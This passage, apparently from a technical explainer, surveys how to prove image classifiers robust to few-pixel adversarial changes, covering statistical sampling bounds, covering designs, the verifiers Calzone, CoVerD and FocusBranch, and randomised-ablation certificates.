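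However, a 784-pixel image has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, so an upper limit of 0.0003 still allows anywhere from zero to about 4.7 million vulnerable sets. With one failure in the sample, the limit rises to 0.00047, or 7.4 million sets. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so with no failures its upper limit is 0.00037, or 5.8 million sets.

The attacker needs only one of these sets and doesn't choose at random. Random sampling can miss even very simple attacks. Suppose changing two particular pixels is enough to fool the network. Then all 305,371 four-pixel sets that contain both pixels are vulnerable. These are only 0.002% of all four-pixel sets, so a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them 82% of the time.

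A larger sample doesn't solve this. Ruling out a single vulnerable set with 95% confidence would require certifying 95% of all the sets, even when sampling without replacement.

In the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, {c, d} is the only vulnerable pair out of six. A random sample of three different pairs misses it half the time. After three certified pairs, the binomial limit still allows up to 63% of pairs to be vulnerable, so it isn't misleading here. A random block of three pixels also has a one-half chance of including {c, d}, and checking the block takes only one run of the verifier.

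### Ten thousand blocks of fifty pixels

On a real image, the advantage of larger blocks is much greater. A random 50-pixel block contains a given four-pixel set with probability 230,300/15.6 billion, or 1.47 × 10^−5. The chance that at least one of 10,000 blocks contains it is

1 − (1 − 1.47 × 10^−5)^10,000,

or about 14%. A single vulnerable set would therefore escape the sample 86% of the time. But this is the hardest case, because the attacker has to change all four pixels. If a smaller group of pixels is enough, far more blocks contain the whole group:

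| Pixels in the only group that permits an attack | 10,000 sets of four miss the attack | 10,000 blocks of fifty miss the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 2 | 82% | Almost never |
| 3 | 99.95% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 86% |

As before, if the verifier certifies all 10,000 sampled blocks, the binomial limit gives 95% confidence that it would fail on at most 0.0003 of all possible blocks. But the verifier now fails on every block that contains a vulnerable set, so far fewer vulnerable sets are compatible with this limit. The limit allows about 20 if they have no pixels in common, or 781 if they all share the same three pixels.

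Sampling enough blocks gives a reliable test of robustness. An image with a vulnerable set can pass only if no sampled block contains that set. With 312,000 blocks, the probability of this is 1%, so a vulnerable image would pass at most 1% of the time, even if it had only one vulnerable set. Sampling individual four-pixel sets instead would take about 72 billion random draws to give the same assurance, far more than the number of such sets.

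All 312,000 blocks have to pass, which is the difficult part. In the MNIST example, about 6% of 34-pixel blocks failed even though the image was robust, and 50-pixel blocks would presumably have failed more often.

### When a random sample becomes a proof

The 1% error rate above applies to each image, but there is no such error if the blocks form a covering and the verifier certifies all of them. The union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, shows how many random blocks are enough to form a covering.

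1. Let p = 1.47 × 10^−5 be the probability that a random 50-pixel block contains a given four-pixel set.
2. All n blocks miss that set with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. There are N = 1.56 × 10^10 sets, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^n.
4. This falls to 1% when n is about ln(100N)/p, or 1.9 million.

So 1.9 million random blocks form a covering with 99% probability. Certifying them all would take about nine hours on one graphics processor, at 17 milliseconds per block.

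A perfectly efficient covering would need far fewer blocks. Each block contains 230,300 four-pixel sets, so it takes about 67,800 blocks to contain them all, even if no set appears in more than one block. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues give this counting bound in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*. A stronger bound by Schönheim, which Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995) describe in *New constructions for covering designs* as the best general lower bound, raises the minimum to 69,416.

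The random covering is 28 times the counting minimum because random blocks cover many sets repeatedly while a few remain uncovered. The union bound accounts for little of this excess, since on average about 100 sets are still uncovered with 1.28 million blocks, and about one with 1.59 million. The logarithm in step 4 also appears in *Threshold Progressions in a Variety of Covering and Packing Contexts* (2018), which studies how many sets a random collection of blocks leaves uncovered.

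Stopping the random sampling early and adding a block for each uncovered set can save about half the blocks. After 837,500 random blocks, about 67,800 sets remain uncovered on average, so the full covering has about 905,000 blocks. This matches an upper bound by Erdős and Spencer, which *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) proves by starting from independent random blocks. Constructed coverings still need far fewer blocks for images of this size.

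A computer can also remove the remaining 1% of doubt. At t = 4, it can keep one bit for each set of four pixels, which takes about 2 gigabytes, and mark the sets inside each block. If it marks every bit, the blocks definitely form a covering. One check is enough for all 784-pixel images, because a covering doesn't depend on the network or the pixel values. At t = 6, the same table would take about 40 terabytes.

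Every block in the covering must be certified, however the covering was obtained. Discarding failed blocks and drawing replacements invalidates the proof. If the image has one vulnerable four-pixel set, about 28 of the 1.9 million blocks contain it, and all of them fail. Replacing them until 1.9 million blocks have passed always produces a full collection of certified blocks, but none of those blocks contains the vulnerable set. A sound procedure has to resolve each failed block, either by splitting it into smaller blocks or by showing that other certified blocks contain all its four-pixel sets.

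### Sampling by importance score

Most of the pixels drawn by uniform sampling hardly matter. One could instead draw high-scoring pixels more often, as the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does. This finds vulnerable sets faster if the scores are good, but it also changes what the certified share means.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lets the analyst draw inputs from any distribution and estimates how often a yes-or-no property holds under it. With weighted sampling, the binomial limit is still exact, but it applies to the weighted share. If the certified share is 99.9% under weights that favour the centre of the image, the share among all sets may be much lower, or slightly higher.

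Estimating the ordinary share from a weighted sample requires reweighting the results, a method called importance sampling. If there are N sets and the sampling rule draws set S with probability q(S), a failure on S counts as 1/(N·q(S)) instead of 1. The average over the sample is then correct in expectation, as long as every set has some chance of being drawn.

In practice the estimate can be useless. For the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, the gradient scores of a, b, c and d are 2.5, 1, 0 and 0. If the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to the exponential of its total score, {c, d} is drawn only 1.6% of the time, versus 16.7% under uniform sampling. Three independent draws miss it 95% of the time, giving an estimated vulnerable share of zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 355%. The average over many samples is the correct 16.7%, but no single sample gives a sensible answer.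 If the chance were proportional to the total score itself, {c, d} would never be drawn, and reweighting could not correct for the omission.

A safer rule is to make half the draws uniformly and half by score. Every set then has at least half its uniform chance of being drawn, so the ordinary vulnerable share is at most twice the weighted one. After 10,000 certified sets, the 95% limit is 0.0006 instead of the 0.0003 that uniform draws would give, which is a modest drawback if the scores are informative. For anyone who trusts the scores enough to use them, it also makes sense to run one of the attacks from the earlier sections, because a search that uses the results of earlier attempts will usually find a vulnerable set sooner than independent draws.

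Proofs can also show where to sample. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) first uses a sound method to find all the regions where a violation might exist, then estimates the probability of a violation by importance sampling. For pixel sets, one could certify large blocks and sample only from the sets outside them. If the blocks cover 90% of all four-pixel sets, and the verifier certifies 10,000 random sets from the other 10%, the upper bound on the overall vulnerable share falls from 0.0003 to 0.00003, which still allows about 470,000 vulnerable sets.

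### Stopping when the results look good

The 3/n rule assumes that someone chose n before seeing any results. Suppose the verifier would fail on 0.0004 of all sets, which is above the 0.0003 limit. A sample of 10,000 has no failures only 1.8% of the time, so the rule is rarely wrong. But someone who keeps drawing until the verifier has certified 10,000 sets in a row will eventually succeed, after about 134,000 draws on average. Reporting only the final run would give a limit of 0.0003 and leave out about 54 failures. Trying several random seeds or block sizes and reporting only the best result is the same mistake.

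Drawing more subsets after a disappointing result is also a problem. Voráček explains that the first calculation already uses the whole allowed failure probability α, leaving none for a second calculation. A confidence sequence solves this by giving a limit after every draw while keeping the probability that any of these limits is wrong below α.

One way to build it is to calculate the limit only when the number of draws reaches a power of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), with an error rate of α/(j(j + 1)) at draw 2^j. These error rates add up to α, so by the union bound, the chance that any of the limits is wrong is at most α. After 8,192 certified sets, the upper limit is about 0.0010, compared with 0.00037 for a sample size chosen in advance.

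The other construction Voráček describes uses an imaginary gambler. For each possible value of the certified share, the gambler bets on every result at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. With fair odds, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so any value at which the gambler does so can be rejected with 95% confidence, whenever it happens. After 10,000 certified sets, this gives a limit of about 0.0008, which is 2.7 times as high as the fixed-sample limit, but sampling can stop or continue at any time.

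A pilot sample can be used to choose k or n, provided that the final limit uses only fresh draws. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* uses a small first sample to choose the total sample size but also includes that sample in the final count. The total therefore depends on the early results, so the count does not follow an exact binomial distribution.

### The case for accepting a small failure probability

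There are serious arguments for sampling, but most of them concern how likely a violation is rather than whether one exists. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the probability that a random input violates a requirement, an approach now known as statistical verification. They argue that a network for recognising objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some violations, and that even if it had none, proving so would probably be infeasible. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe to use. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it can be enough to show that the probability of failure is below the tolerated level.

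*Robustness of Neural Networks* makes a similar argument. It requires only that the network be robust with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, because real inputs come from distributions that nobody designed to cause errors.

Plain sampling is poor at measuring very small probabilities, and Webb and colleagues use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting instead:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their margins.
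2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and note the highest margin among them.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy randomly many times, rejecting moves that raise its margin above the noted level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero. Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so a one-in-a-trillion event takes about 12 rounds.
5. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum first, stop and report zero.

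They tested this on 500 requirements for a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the requirements could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed 8 of them, even with 10 billion inputs for each requirement. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation where none existed. This is good evidence for splitting, but it also shows that a large random sample with no violations doesn't prove that a requirement always holds.

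Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an explicit and effective adversary. The violations may be rarer than the preset minimum, or have probability zero under the chosen distribution. For example, Gaussian noise changes every pixel, so it has zero probability of producing a few-pixel attack that changes only four.

Later work has made the probability estimates more rigorous. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps its margin under small Gaussian noise with at least a required probability. It splits the problem into cases by whether individual ReLUs are on or off and estimates the probability of each case by sampling, so its result holds only at a given confidence level. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to locate the boundary between safe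 and unsafe inputs. It then finds regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, which gives a guaranteed range for the safe probability. Both methods still verify only a probability over random inputs.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for regulating AI systems. According to the paper, sampling works without access to a network's internals and can scale to modern networks, given a suitable sampling method. But how reliable the result is also depends, according to the paper, on the distribution of the samples, which is the main difficulty in applying the idea to pixels.

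Certifying a random sample of pixel sets can help bound the risk from random pixel faults. Suppose a camera occasionally corrupts four random pixels in a frame, and the verifier has certified all 10,000 randomly chosen four-pixel sets on a typical frame. With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 such faults would hit a set that the verifier can't certify. The true error rate is probably lower, because the fault would also have to produce harmful values and some uncertified sets are safe. Whether this is good enough depends on how often faults occur. If every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video had a new fault, up to 32 frames an hour could be at risk.

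The estimate also assumes that the faults are spread evenly over the image. Real sensor faults can affect neighbouring pixels or a whole row, and uniformly drawn sets almost never have these patterns. To cover such faults, the sample would have to be drawn from a model of the camera's actual faults.

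## Using sampled subsets to plan a full proof

Running the verifier on a random sample of blocks shows how often it succeeds on blocks of each size and how long it takes. A program can use these figures to choose the fastest way to complete a full proof. The sample affects only which blocks the verifier checks and in what order. It can't prove an image robust, so the program reports "robust" only when the sets of images it has proved safe together cover the whole few-pixel ball.

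### Covering designs

A covering whose blocks all have the same size is called a covering design. Its parameters are the number of points v (here, pixels), the block size k and the number t. Fewer blocks are better because the verifier has to run on each block at least once.

The standard small example is the Fano plane, which covers all pairs of seven points with seven blocks of three:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

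Seven points form 21 pairs, and each block contains three pairs. Since 7 × 3 = 21, every pair lies in exactly one block, and no covering with blocks of three can be smaller. For a seven-pixel image and t = 2, seven certificates would be enough, instead of one for each of the 21 pairs.

The blocks of a covering can also have different sizes. Three blocks are enough for the four-pixel network, whose margin is M − 2.5a − b − 4·max(0, c + d − 1). At M = 4.25 and t = 2, linear bound propagation gives:

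| Block | Pairs it contains | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | 0.75 |
| {a, b, d} | {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, d} | 0.75 |
| {c, d} | {c, d} | 0.25 |

The three blocks contain all six pairs and every bound is above zero, so the network is robust. At M = 3.75 the bounds would be 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. The failed block {c, d} has exactly t pixels, so an exact solver would settle it and find the attack.

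This covering works because it never puts c and d in a block with a third pixel. The blocks {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} also contain every pair, but {a, c, d} fails at M = 4.25. On a real image, nobody knows beforehand which blocks will fail, but a sample can give a rough estimate of how many will.

The Schönheim bound, which gave a minimum of 69,416 blocks in the earlier MNIST example, comes from a short counting argument:

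1. Take one pixel and the blocks that contain it. With that pixel removed, these blocks have k − 1 pixels each, and they must cover every set of t − 1 of the other v − 1 pixels.
2. If this smaller problem needs at least n blocks, then every pixel lies in at least n blocks of the original covering.
3. The v pixels therefore have at least v·n places in blocks. Each block has k places, so there are at least v·n/k blocks, rounded up.
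4. Apply the same argument to the smaller problem until t = 1, where the minimum is v/k, rounded up.

For the Fano plane, the smaller problem has six points and blocks of two, so it needs three blocks. The bound is then 7 × 3/3 = 7, which the Fano plane reaches. According to Shapira and colleagues, most known coverings for t above 3 are far larger than the bound.

### Choosing block sizes from samples: Calzone

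Calzone, from 2023, was the first of these verifiers to build a full proof around a covering. It works as follows:

1. For each block size up to 99, draw 400 random blocks, run a fast incomplete verifier on each, and record the success rate and the average time.
2. From these figures, choose a decreasing series of block sizes that ends at t.
3. Take a covering of the image with blocks of the largest chosen size, and run the verifier on every block.
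4. Replace each failed block with blocks of the next size that cover every t-pixel set inside it.
5. Send a failed block of exactly t pixels to the exact integer-programming solver. If the solver finds an attack, report "not robust".
6. When no blocks remain, report "robust".

Step 2 uses dynamic programming, a method that solves small problems first and reuses their answers in larger ones. Let p(k) be the sampled success rate for blocks of k pixels, s(k) the average time of one run, and N(k, j) the number of j-pixel blocks needed to split a k-pixel block. The expected time to settle one k-pixel block is then, in outline,

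T(k) = s(k) + (1 − p(k)) × the smallest value of N(k, j)·T(j) over all sizes j below k.

For k = t, the exact solver's time replaces the last factor. The program computes T(k) upwards from k = t, so it always has the values of T(j) it needs. To pick the first block size, it multiplies T(k) by the number of blocks in the covering of the whole image.

In the earlier MNIST example with t = 4, for instance, 5.95% of 34-pixel blocks and 34.15% of 41-pixel blocks failed, at 16 and 17 milliseconds per run. Suppose, optimistically, that coverings as small as the Schönheim bound were available for both sizes:

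| | Start with 34 pixels | Start with 41 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the first covering | 347,981 | 157,967 |
| Time to run them all on one GPU | 93 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Blocks that fail | about 20,700 | about 53,900 |

One can replace a failed 41-pixel block with five 34-pixel blocks, leaving out a different group of seven pixels each time. Any four pixels touch at most four of the five groups, so at least one new block contains all four. Running these smaller blocks takes another 72 minutes, which brings the total for the 41-pixel start to 117 minutes. This leaves about 16,000 failed 34-pixel blocks, compared with 20,700 when starting with 34 pixels. Starting with 34 pixels is faster unless each failed 34-pixel block takes more than about 0.3 seconds to settle.

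The calculation treats the pieces of a failed block as random blocks of the same size. The pieces probably fail more often than random blocks do, because some still contain the pixels that made the original block fail, so the predicted time for splitting is likely too low.

A sample of 400 is small but adequate for this purpose. If the true success rate is 94%, the sampled rate typically differs from it by about one percentage point. At t = 4, the sampling requires 38,400 runs of the verifier, which take about ten minutes on one GPU at 16 milliseconds per run.

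Calzone's main weakness is the size of its first coverings. It takes them from a stored database built with general methods, which work poorly when there are as many points as an image has pixels. At t = 5, it often failed to finish within five hours.

### Blocks of unequal size: CoVerD

CoVerD (Shapira et al., 2024) keeps Calzone's sampling and splitting but uses finite geometry to build a much smaller first covering. A finite geometry has a limited number of points. Its lines, planes and higher-dimensional equivalents are called flats, and all flats of the same dimension contain the same number of points. Any two points share a line, and more generally any t points share a flat of dimension t − 1, so the flats of that dimension form a covering. The smallest example is the Fano plane, whose seven lines are the blocks.

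Such geometries exist only for certain sizes. A geometry of dimension m has (q^(m+1) − 1)/(q − 1) points and blocks of (q^t − 1)/(q − 1) points, where q must be a power of a prime. No choice of q and m gives the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Even when the number of pixels fits, the blocks may be too large. For an image of 364 pixels and t = 5, the only available blocks have 121 pixels, a third of the image, and a verifier would rarely certify a block of that size.

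CoVerD therefore starts with a geometry that has more points than the image has pixels. It assigns the pixels to points at random and deletes the unused points from every block. Any set of pixels that a block contained before the deletion is still in that block afterwards, so the result is a covering for any random assignment.

Keeping points 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the Fano plane, for example, leaves the blocks {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, plus three single points, which contain no pairs. In the four-pixel network at M = 4.25, if points 1 to 4 stand for a, b, c and d in that order, the verifier certifies all four blocks without splitting any. If points 1, 2 and 3 stand for b, c and d, the block {b, c, d} fails because changing all three pixels gives a margin of −0.75, and the program has to split it into pairs. Both assignments lead to a valid proof, but the second takes longer.

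For an MNIST image with t = 4, one could take q = 16 and m = 4. This geometry has 69,905 points and the same number of blocks. After deletion, the blocks contain 49 pixels on average. The Schönheim lower bound for blocks of exactly 49 pixels is 73,872 blocks, so this covering has about 5% fewer blocks than a covering with that fixed block size would need. The best random covering in the earlier example, with 50-pixel blocks, had about 905,000 blocks.

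A covering can be smaller than the bound because the bound applies only to blocks of equal size. Large blocks contain disproportionately many sets. One block of 60 pixels and one of 40 together contain 579,025 four-pixel sets, 26% more than two blocks of 50. Shapira and colleagues report these covering sizes as multiples of the Schönheim bound:

| | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calzone | 4.04 | 8.4 |
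| CoVerD | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Unequal blocks make planning harder, because success rates depend on block size and the coverings are too large to build every candidate and count the blocks of each size. But every point of the geometry lies in the same number of blocks, and every pair of points lies together in a fixed number of blocks. These two numbers determine the mean and variance of the block sizes, whichever points CoVerD keeps. In the MNIST example, the standard deviation is 6.7, so most blocks have between about 36 and 62 pixels.

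CoVerD uses the mean and variance to estimate how many blocks of each size a candidate covering would have. It combines this estimate with the sampled success rates and times to predict the total time for each candidate, and builds only the best one. To save memory, it generates the blocks during the proof and divides them among the GPUs.

On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at t = 5. It also proved some images robust within 42 minutes at t = 6, a budget that Calzone didn't attempt. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later found that adding the top-t bound made CoVerD about three times as fast again.

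### Allowing some changes outside the block: FocusBranch

A block certificate covers an attack only if all the changed pixels lie inside the block. FocusBranch, the 2026 verifier from Deng and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. It divides the ball into cases, each with a focus set of pixels and a level l between 0 and t. A case includes every image in the ball with at most t − l changed pixels outside the focus set, so an attacker who changes t pixels must change at least l of them inside the focus set.

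For example, let t = 4, l = 2 and the focus set be {1, 3, 7, 8}. An image that changes pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the case, because only two of them lie outside the focus set. An image that changes pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not belong, because three of them lie outside it.

At level 0, the case is the whole few-pixel ball. At level t, no changes are allowed outside the focus set, so the case is an ordinary block in which at most t pixels can change. The levels in between can cover far more than a block. On an MNIST image with t = 5, a level-1 case with a single focus pixel covers 15.5 billion five-pixel sets, while a 50-pixel block contains 2.1 million. Certifying the level-1 case for each of the 784 pixels would prove the image robust. These cases are harder to certify than blocks because four of the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image.

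The bound for each case modifies the top-t bound. It starts from the linear lower bound on the margin and subtracts the l largest contributions inside the focus set, then the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels. For a linear function this is the exact worst case, because the attacker has to make l changes in the focus set and can make the others anywhere. As with the top-t bound, FocusBranch also applies this rule to the limits on each ReLU's input.

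If the bound isn't above zero, FocusBranch splits the case in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than l pixels, FocusBranch replaces it with smaller focus sets that together contain every set of l of its pixels. The level stays the same.
- If the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch creates a new case for each pixel outside it, adding that pixel to the focus set and raising the level by one.

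When the level and the size of the focus set both equal t, neither split is possible, and the case goes to the exact solver. Here is the whole process on the four-pixel network at M = 4.25, starting from level 0:

| Level | Focus set | Deduction | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | 2.5 + 2 | −0.25 | Split |
| 1 | {a} | 2.5 + 1 | 0.75 | Certified |
| 1 | {b} | 1 + 2.5 | 0.75 | Certified |
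| 1 | {c} | 2 + 2.5 | −0.25 | Split |
| 1 | {d} | 2 + 2.5 | −0.25 | Split |
| 2 | {c, d} | 2 + 2 | 0.25 | Certified |

With focus set {a}, only one pixel other than a can change. Pixels c and d can't both change, so the ReLU's output stays at 0 and the bound is exact. The same holds for {b}. Splitting {c} produces {a, c}, {b, c} and {c, d}. FocusBranch discards {a, c} and {b, c} because the certificates for {a} and {b} already cover them. It discards {a, d} and {b, d} for the same reason, which leaves only {c, d}.

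Starting at level 1 would have saved one calculation. On a real image the starting level can matter much more, and FocusBranch chooses it by sampling. In the main experiments it drew up to 800 cases for each focus-set size at each level, with focus sets of up to 200 pixels. It also drew up to 20,000 cases per level whose focus sets had exactly l pixels, or 2,000 on most convolutional networks. It uses the success rates and times from these samples to predict how long the proof would take from each starting level, then starts at the level with the shortest predicted time.

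The preferred level depended strongly on the type of network. At t = 5, FocusBranch started below level t for 290 of the 367 images it verified on fully connected networks, but for only one of 274 on convolutional networks. The small windows in a convolutional network's early layers, which loosen the top-t bound, also affect the preferred level, because even one change that the attacker can place freely may have a large effect on a neuron.

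### What the verifiers can prove

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with CoVerD, with and without the top-t bound, at t = 5. They used 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, four GPUs and a limit of half an hour per image. After they left out misclassified images and images with known attacks, 740 instances remained, each consisting of one image and one network.

| Networks | Instances | CoVerD | CoVerD with top-t bound | FocusBranch |
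|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 421 | 1 | 179 | 367 |
| Five convolutional | 319 | 99 | 196 | 274 |
| All | 740 | 100 | 375 | 641 |

The time limit put CoVerD at a disadvantage, since its own evaluation allowed five hours per image. FocusBranch also bounds many cases at once on each GPU, which the older programs don't do. To test the algorithm without this advantage, Deng and colleagues reran FocusBranch and the improved CoVerD on a single GPU without parallel work, mostly at t = 5 and 6. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 292 instances and CoVerD verified 197. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 to CoVerD's 155, although it had been far ahead in the main comparison. Its new way of dividing the ball therefore helps on fully connected networks, but its lead on convolutional ones comes mainly from processing cases in batches.

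Using samples to choose the starting level helped where the best level varied. On one fully connected network at t = 5, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 instances, compared with 49 when it always started at level 0 and 56 when it always started at level t.

Across all budgets, only 7.4% of the verified instances needed the exact solver even once. Used alone on the whole problem, the solver verified no instances on convolutional networks and 1,245 on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch verified 1,599.

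FocusBranch's success rate falls quickly as the budget grows:

| Budget t | Instances without a known attack | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

The row for t = 3 includes 14 instances on two harder networks. Some of the unverified images may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has found, but the number of pixel sets also grows about 130-fold between t = 5 and t = 6. The improved CoVerD verified 131 instances at t = 6.

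Results for individual networks vary widely around the averages. At t = 6, FocusBranch verified 55 of 62 instances on one convolutional MNIST network but only 4 of 47 on a convolutional Fashion-MNIST network. Training also made a difference. On one fully connected network, FocusBranch verified 13 of 59 instances before the network was retrained with a method designed to make few-pixel robustness provable, and 29 of 60 afterwards.

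Larger networks are difficult even at t = 3. Deng and colleagues tried only ten images on the largest network, which had 34,688 neurons, and allowed an hour for each. FocusBranch verified eight of the nine that the network classified correctly, in about 13 minutes on average. On a CIFAR-10 network it verified four of five instances. In both cases the bounds were loose, so the proofs relied heavily on the exact solver. These experiments were far smaller in scale than the attacks described earlier, which can change 50 pixels in a photograph of 50,176 pixels.

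FocusBranch is also slow to find attacks. It finishes all the cases at one level before moving to the next, so the exact solver may not reach a vulnerable set until late. It makes sense to run a strong attack first and use the verifier only on images where the attack fails, as Deng and colleagues did for most of their networks.

### When the sampled estimates are wrong

Suppose a program samples two blocks of three pixels from the four-pixel network at M = 4.25 and happens to draw {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}. Both pass, so it estimates a success rate of 100% for blocks of three, although the true rate is 50%. It predicts that a covering with three such blocks will take three runs of the verifier, and chooses {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. The last two fail, and splitting each into pairs adds six runs. This makes nine runs in total, whereas checking the six pairs directly would have taken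 six. The program still reaches the correct verdict, and at M = 3.75 it would still find the attack on {c, d} with the same bad plan.

Rare failures cause the same problem on real images. If one block in a thousand fails, a sample of 800 contains no failures 45% of the time. The planner may then choose very large blocks, and splitting the few that fail can produce very many smaller ones. FocusBranch looks for these failures with a greedy search before it samples. The search starts from the whole ball, keeps the cases with the worst bounds at each level, up to 50 (or five on convolutional networks), and splits only those. If it finds unproved cases at a level that could begin with a CoVerD-style covering, FocusBranch limits that covering's average block size to 15 pixels.

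The planner can also make errors when it predicts how many cases will survive at later levels. A case with exactly l focus pixels needs checking only if FocusBranch certified none of the smaller cases that contain it. The planner estimates how many such cases there are by multiplying the number of l-pixel sets by the square of the failure rate at the previous level. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this formula is inaccurate but say it works in practice.

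The formula can be wrong when failures are concentrated in a few pixels, because they then overlap much more often than it assumes. Suppose an MNIST image has eight troublesome pixels, and a case fails exactly when all its focus pixels are among these eight. For pairs, the formula predicts 32 failing cases, close to the true number of 28. For triples, it predicts one, but there are 56.

Noise in the measured times can also change the plan. When every sampled block passes at several sizes, the success rates are equal, so the planner chooses by speed, which is nearly the same for each size. In the runs without parallel work, FocusBranch verified 15 instances on one network at t = 5 and the improved CoVerD verified 18. A repeat with the same settings reversed the order, with 18 for FocusBranch and 12 for CoVerD. A later version of FocusBranch fits smooth curves to the sampled rates and times,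 and it chose the same plan in every repeated test. The published results come from the earlier version.

FocusBranch skips an image and counts it as unresolved if the predicted time is more than twice the limit. An overestimate can therefore make it skip an image that it could have verified.

None of these errors can make FocusBranch report a vulnerable image as "robust", because the certificates don't use sampled rates. The new cases from each split together contain every image in the old case. FocusBranch reports "robust" only after a sound bound or the exact solver has cleared all of them, and a vulnerable set would make at least one case fail at every stage. The splitting must end because each step either shrinks the focus set or raises the level, so with unlimited time even the worst plan would settle every image.

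## Classifiers that vote over random pixel subsets

Proving an existing network robust takes too long even for six changed pixels on a small network. The alternative is to build a classifier that is easier to prove robust. Randomised ablation does this by classifying many copies of an image, each showing only a few random pixels, and returning the most common answer. An attacker who changes eight pixels can influence only the copies that show at least one of those pixels.

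### How randomised ablation works

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced the method:

1. Choose s of the image's v pixels at random, with every set of s pixels equally likely.
2. Hide all the other pixels.
3. Classify the result with a base classifier, a neural network trained on such images.
4. Repeat many times with fresh random choices, and return the class with the most votes.

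A class's vote share is the fraction of the C(v, s) possible choices for which the base classifier picks that class. These exact shares define the voting classifier, and the repetition in step 4 only estimates them.

The base classifier needs to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore give each greyscale pixel two channels, x and 1 − x. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no shade of grey can produce. Colour pixels get six channels in the same way. Setting hidden pixels to the average pixel value of the training set worked almost as well. Few real pixels have exactly that value, so the network can usually distinguish them from hidden pixels.

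An ordinary network would do badly with 94% of an image missing, so the base classifier trains on images with only s random pixels visible. The CIFAR-10 networks still memorised much of their training set, even though the visible pixels kept changing. With 75 pixels visible, one network classified 99.3% of the training images correctly but only 74.1% of the test images.

### Deriving the certificate

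Suppose an attacker changes t pixels.

1. If a copy shows none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the copy that the original image would have produced, so its vote stays the same.
2. Of the C(v, s) ways to choose the visible pixels, C(v − t, s) avoid all the changed ones.
3. The fraction of copies that show at least one changed pixel is therefore Δ = 1 − C(v − t, s)/C(v, s).
4. At worst, the attacker controls all of these votes, so no class's share can rise or fall by more than Δ.
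5. If the winner's share minus Δ is above one half, the winner keeps an outright majority, and the answer doesn't change.

For an MNIST image with s = 45 and t = 8,

Δ = 1 − (739 × 738 × … × 732)/(784 × 783 × … × 777),

which is about 0.378. The winner's share must therefore exceed 0.878. Other budgets give:

| Budget t | Δ | Share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | above 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.211 | above 0.711 |
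| 8 | 0.378 | above 0.878 |
| 11 | 0.480 | above 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible |

At t = 12, more than half the copies show a changed pixel, so this rule can't certify even a unanimous vote.

The derivation assumes only that the base classifier is deterministic. It requires no bounds on the network's ReLUs, so the method works for networks far too large for the verifiers described earlier. But the certificate is pessimistic, because it assumes that one changed pixel in a subset is always enough to change that subset's vote.

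### Estimating the vote shares

An MNIST image has more than 10^73 sets of 45 pixels, so the exact shares cannot be computed. Levine and Feizi classify 1,000 random copies to find the likely winner, then 10,000 new ones to estimate its share. Reusing the first sample would bias the estimate upward, because the winner was chosen for its high share in that sample. From the second sample they compute a lower confidence limit on the share, as for a sample of certified blocks, with α = 5%. In the example with t = 8, the winner needs about 8,840 of the 10,000 votes for this limit to exceed 0.878.

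For each image, this step has up to a 5% chance of setting the limit above the true share, in which case the certificate may be wrong. Over 10,000 test images, up to 500 limits could be too high on average, but a certificate still holds if the true share is high enough. Levine and Feizi repeated the certification on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, and the median results stayed the same.

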